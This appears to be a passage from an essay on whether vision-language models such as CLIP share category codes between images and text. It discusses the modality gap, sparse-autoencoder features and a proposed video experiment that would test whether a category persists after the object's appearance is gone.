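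So in these models, reading "iPod" differs from recognising an iPod, and a defender of Burge can say that seeing the written word need not count as seeing something as an iPod. However, two routes can lead to the same code, so removing one doesn't show whether the word and the object end up with a shared code or with separate codes that match the same caption. A more direct test would train a probe to recognise photographs of iPods, then give it images that contain only the word.

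### The gap between images and captions

CLIP learns by matching images with captions, but it does not place a photograph of a cat and the caption "a cat" in almost the same spot. Images and texts occupy separate regions, a difference that researchers call the modality gap. *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that two images, or two texts, are on average closer together than an image and a text.

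The gap doesn't prevent CLIP from choosing the right caption. In this invented code, the first number gives the category, and the second shows whether the input is an image or a text:

| | Vector | Match with the photograph of a cat |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a cat | (1, 2) | 5 |
| Photograph of a dog | (−1, 2) | 3 |
| Caption "cat" | (1, −2) | −3 |
| Caption "dog" | (−1, −2) | −5 |

The photograph of the cat is closer to the photograph of the dog than to either caption, but it is still closer to the correct caption than to the wrong one. CLIP is trained on how well an image matches one caption relative to other captions, so lowering all of these matches by the same amount does not change the training loss.

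In this code, category has the same direction for images and texts, and a probe trained on the photographs would work on the captions. So the gap is compatible with a shared category direction. Now suppose we add a third number for texture, with 1 for a fur cat, −1 for a porcelain cat and 0 for a caption that doesn't mention texture. The category part is still identical in images and texts, but only the caption has a category without a texture, because every photograph has a texture.

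### Do images and texts use the same features?

To look for shared features in real models, Papadimitriou and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on image and caption embeddings from CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. Most features were active almost only for images or for text, and this was even clearer when they gave more weight to the most active features. In SigLIP2, the 512 most active of 4,096 features accounted for about 99% of all activation. These 512 features were also very similar across training runs, so the split between image and text features probably isn't an accident of one run.

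The features' directions suggest that a common code is still possible despite this. The researchers used each direction as a classifier to distinguish images from texts, and many did little better than chance. A feature can be active only for images even if its direction barely distinguishes images from texts, because the autoencoder allows only a few features to be active at once. Suppose a "cat" feature scores 1 for both a photograph and its caption. If several text-specific features score 2 for the caption, they may take all the available places, and the "cat" feature will be active only for the photograph.

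The researchers also measured how features for images connect to features for texts. For image feature *i* and text feature *j*, the bridge score is

*B*ᵢⱼ = (average of *z*ᵢ × *z*ⱼ over matching images and captions) × (cosine between their directions)

where *z* is a feature's activation. The score is high if the two features are often active for the same image-caption pair and also have similar directions. A visual feature for surfboards, for example, connected to a cluster of text features for related descriptions.

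We would expect these connections if images and texts shared a category direction that the autoencoder had split into several features. We would also expect them if the model had separate codes for images and texts and had learned to align them. The bridge score can't easily distinguish these explanations, because training on matching pairs rewards both. The features also aren't limited to categories, since the common ones include "red".

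*When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) builds structure into the visual side of the autoencoder to make its features more consistent across images and texts. But if an autoencoder finds shared features only with this added structure, they are weaker evidence that the model itself uses them.

The paper also describes models that pass an image network's vectors to a language model, either through a projection layer or through attention, and calls their internal representations highly entangled. In such a model, a category might become independent of appearance only inside the language model, in which case the separation would look more like a product of thought than of vision. To find the layer where this happens, researchers could train a category probe on text vectors at each layer and test it on image vectors, while checking whether other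 probes can still recover the object's colour and pose.

### A preview experiment for networks

In Gordon and Irwin's experiment, people recognised a picture faster if the matching word had appeared earlier in the same moving frame. A version for networks would test whether a model can retain a category after the appearance that produced it is gone. The model would have to process video and carry information from one image to the next, since a model that processes each image separately retains nothing from earlier ones.

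The video would show two identical boxes, with the word "apple" in one and "chair" in the other. The words would disappear, the empty boxes would move, and a blurred picture would appear in one of them for the model to name. Most networks take the same number of steps for every frame, so the test would have to measure accuracy on blurred pictures instead of response time. If the model named 80% of the pictures correctly when the matching word had been in the same box, 76% when it had been in the other box and 70% when neither word matched, the object-specific benefit would be the difference between the first two figures, or 4 percentage points.

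Researchers would first need to show that repeating the same picture in the same box produces a benefit. Without that benefit, the model may not store information about each object, and researchers could learn little from a failure with words. If seeing a picture first helped but seeing a word first didn't, the model's memory would seem to depend on appearance, as the holistic view predicts. If the word helped equally in both boxes, the model would have linked "apple" to apples in general, but not to a particular object.

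A benefit specific to the box would show that something stored for that object doesn't depend on the word and the picture sharing a shape. But the word might have led the model to store a typical apple's appearance, which then helped with the picture. To check this, researchers could sometimes replace the apple with a tomato, which looks more like it, or a banana, which shares its category of fruit. If "apple" helped the model name the tomato but not the banana, the model would probably be storing a generic appearance.

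The experiment should also run in the other direction, from a picture to a word, because reading "apple" is not the same as seeing one. While the boxes were empty, researchers could probe the model's memory for the apple's category, colour, size and orientation. If they could read all four, the category would be usable across formats, but the model would still be storing the apple's appearance with it. The strongest separation would require the category to remain readable after the probes for colour, size and orientation had failed, and the same kinds of probe would need to have worked while the apple was visible. Swapping the stored categories between the two boxes should also change which word benefits from the preview.

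The studies of CLIP did not test whether a model still represents an object's category after the object disappears. Goh et al. and Hufe et al. used single images, and Papadimitriou et al. compared the embeddings of images and captions.
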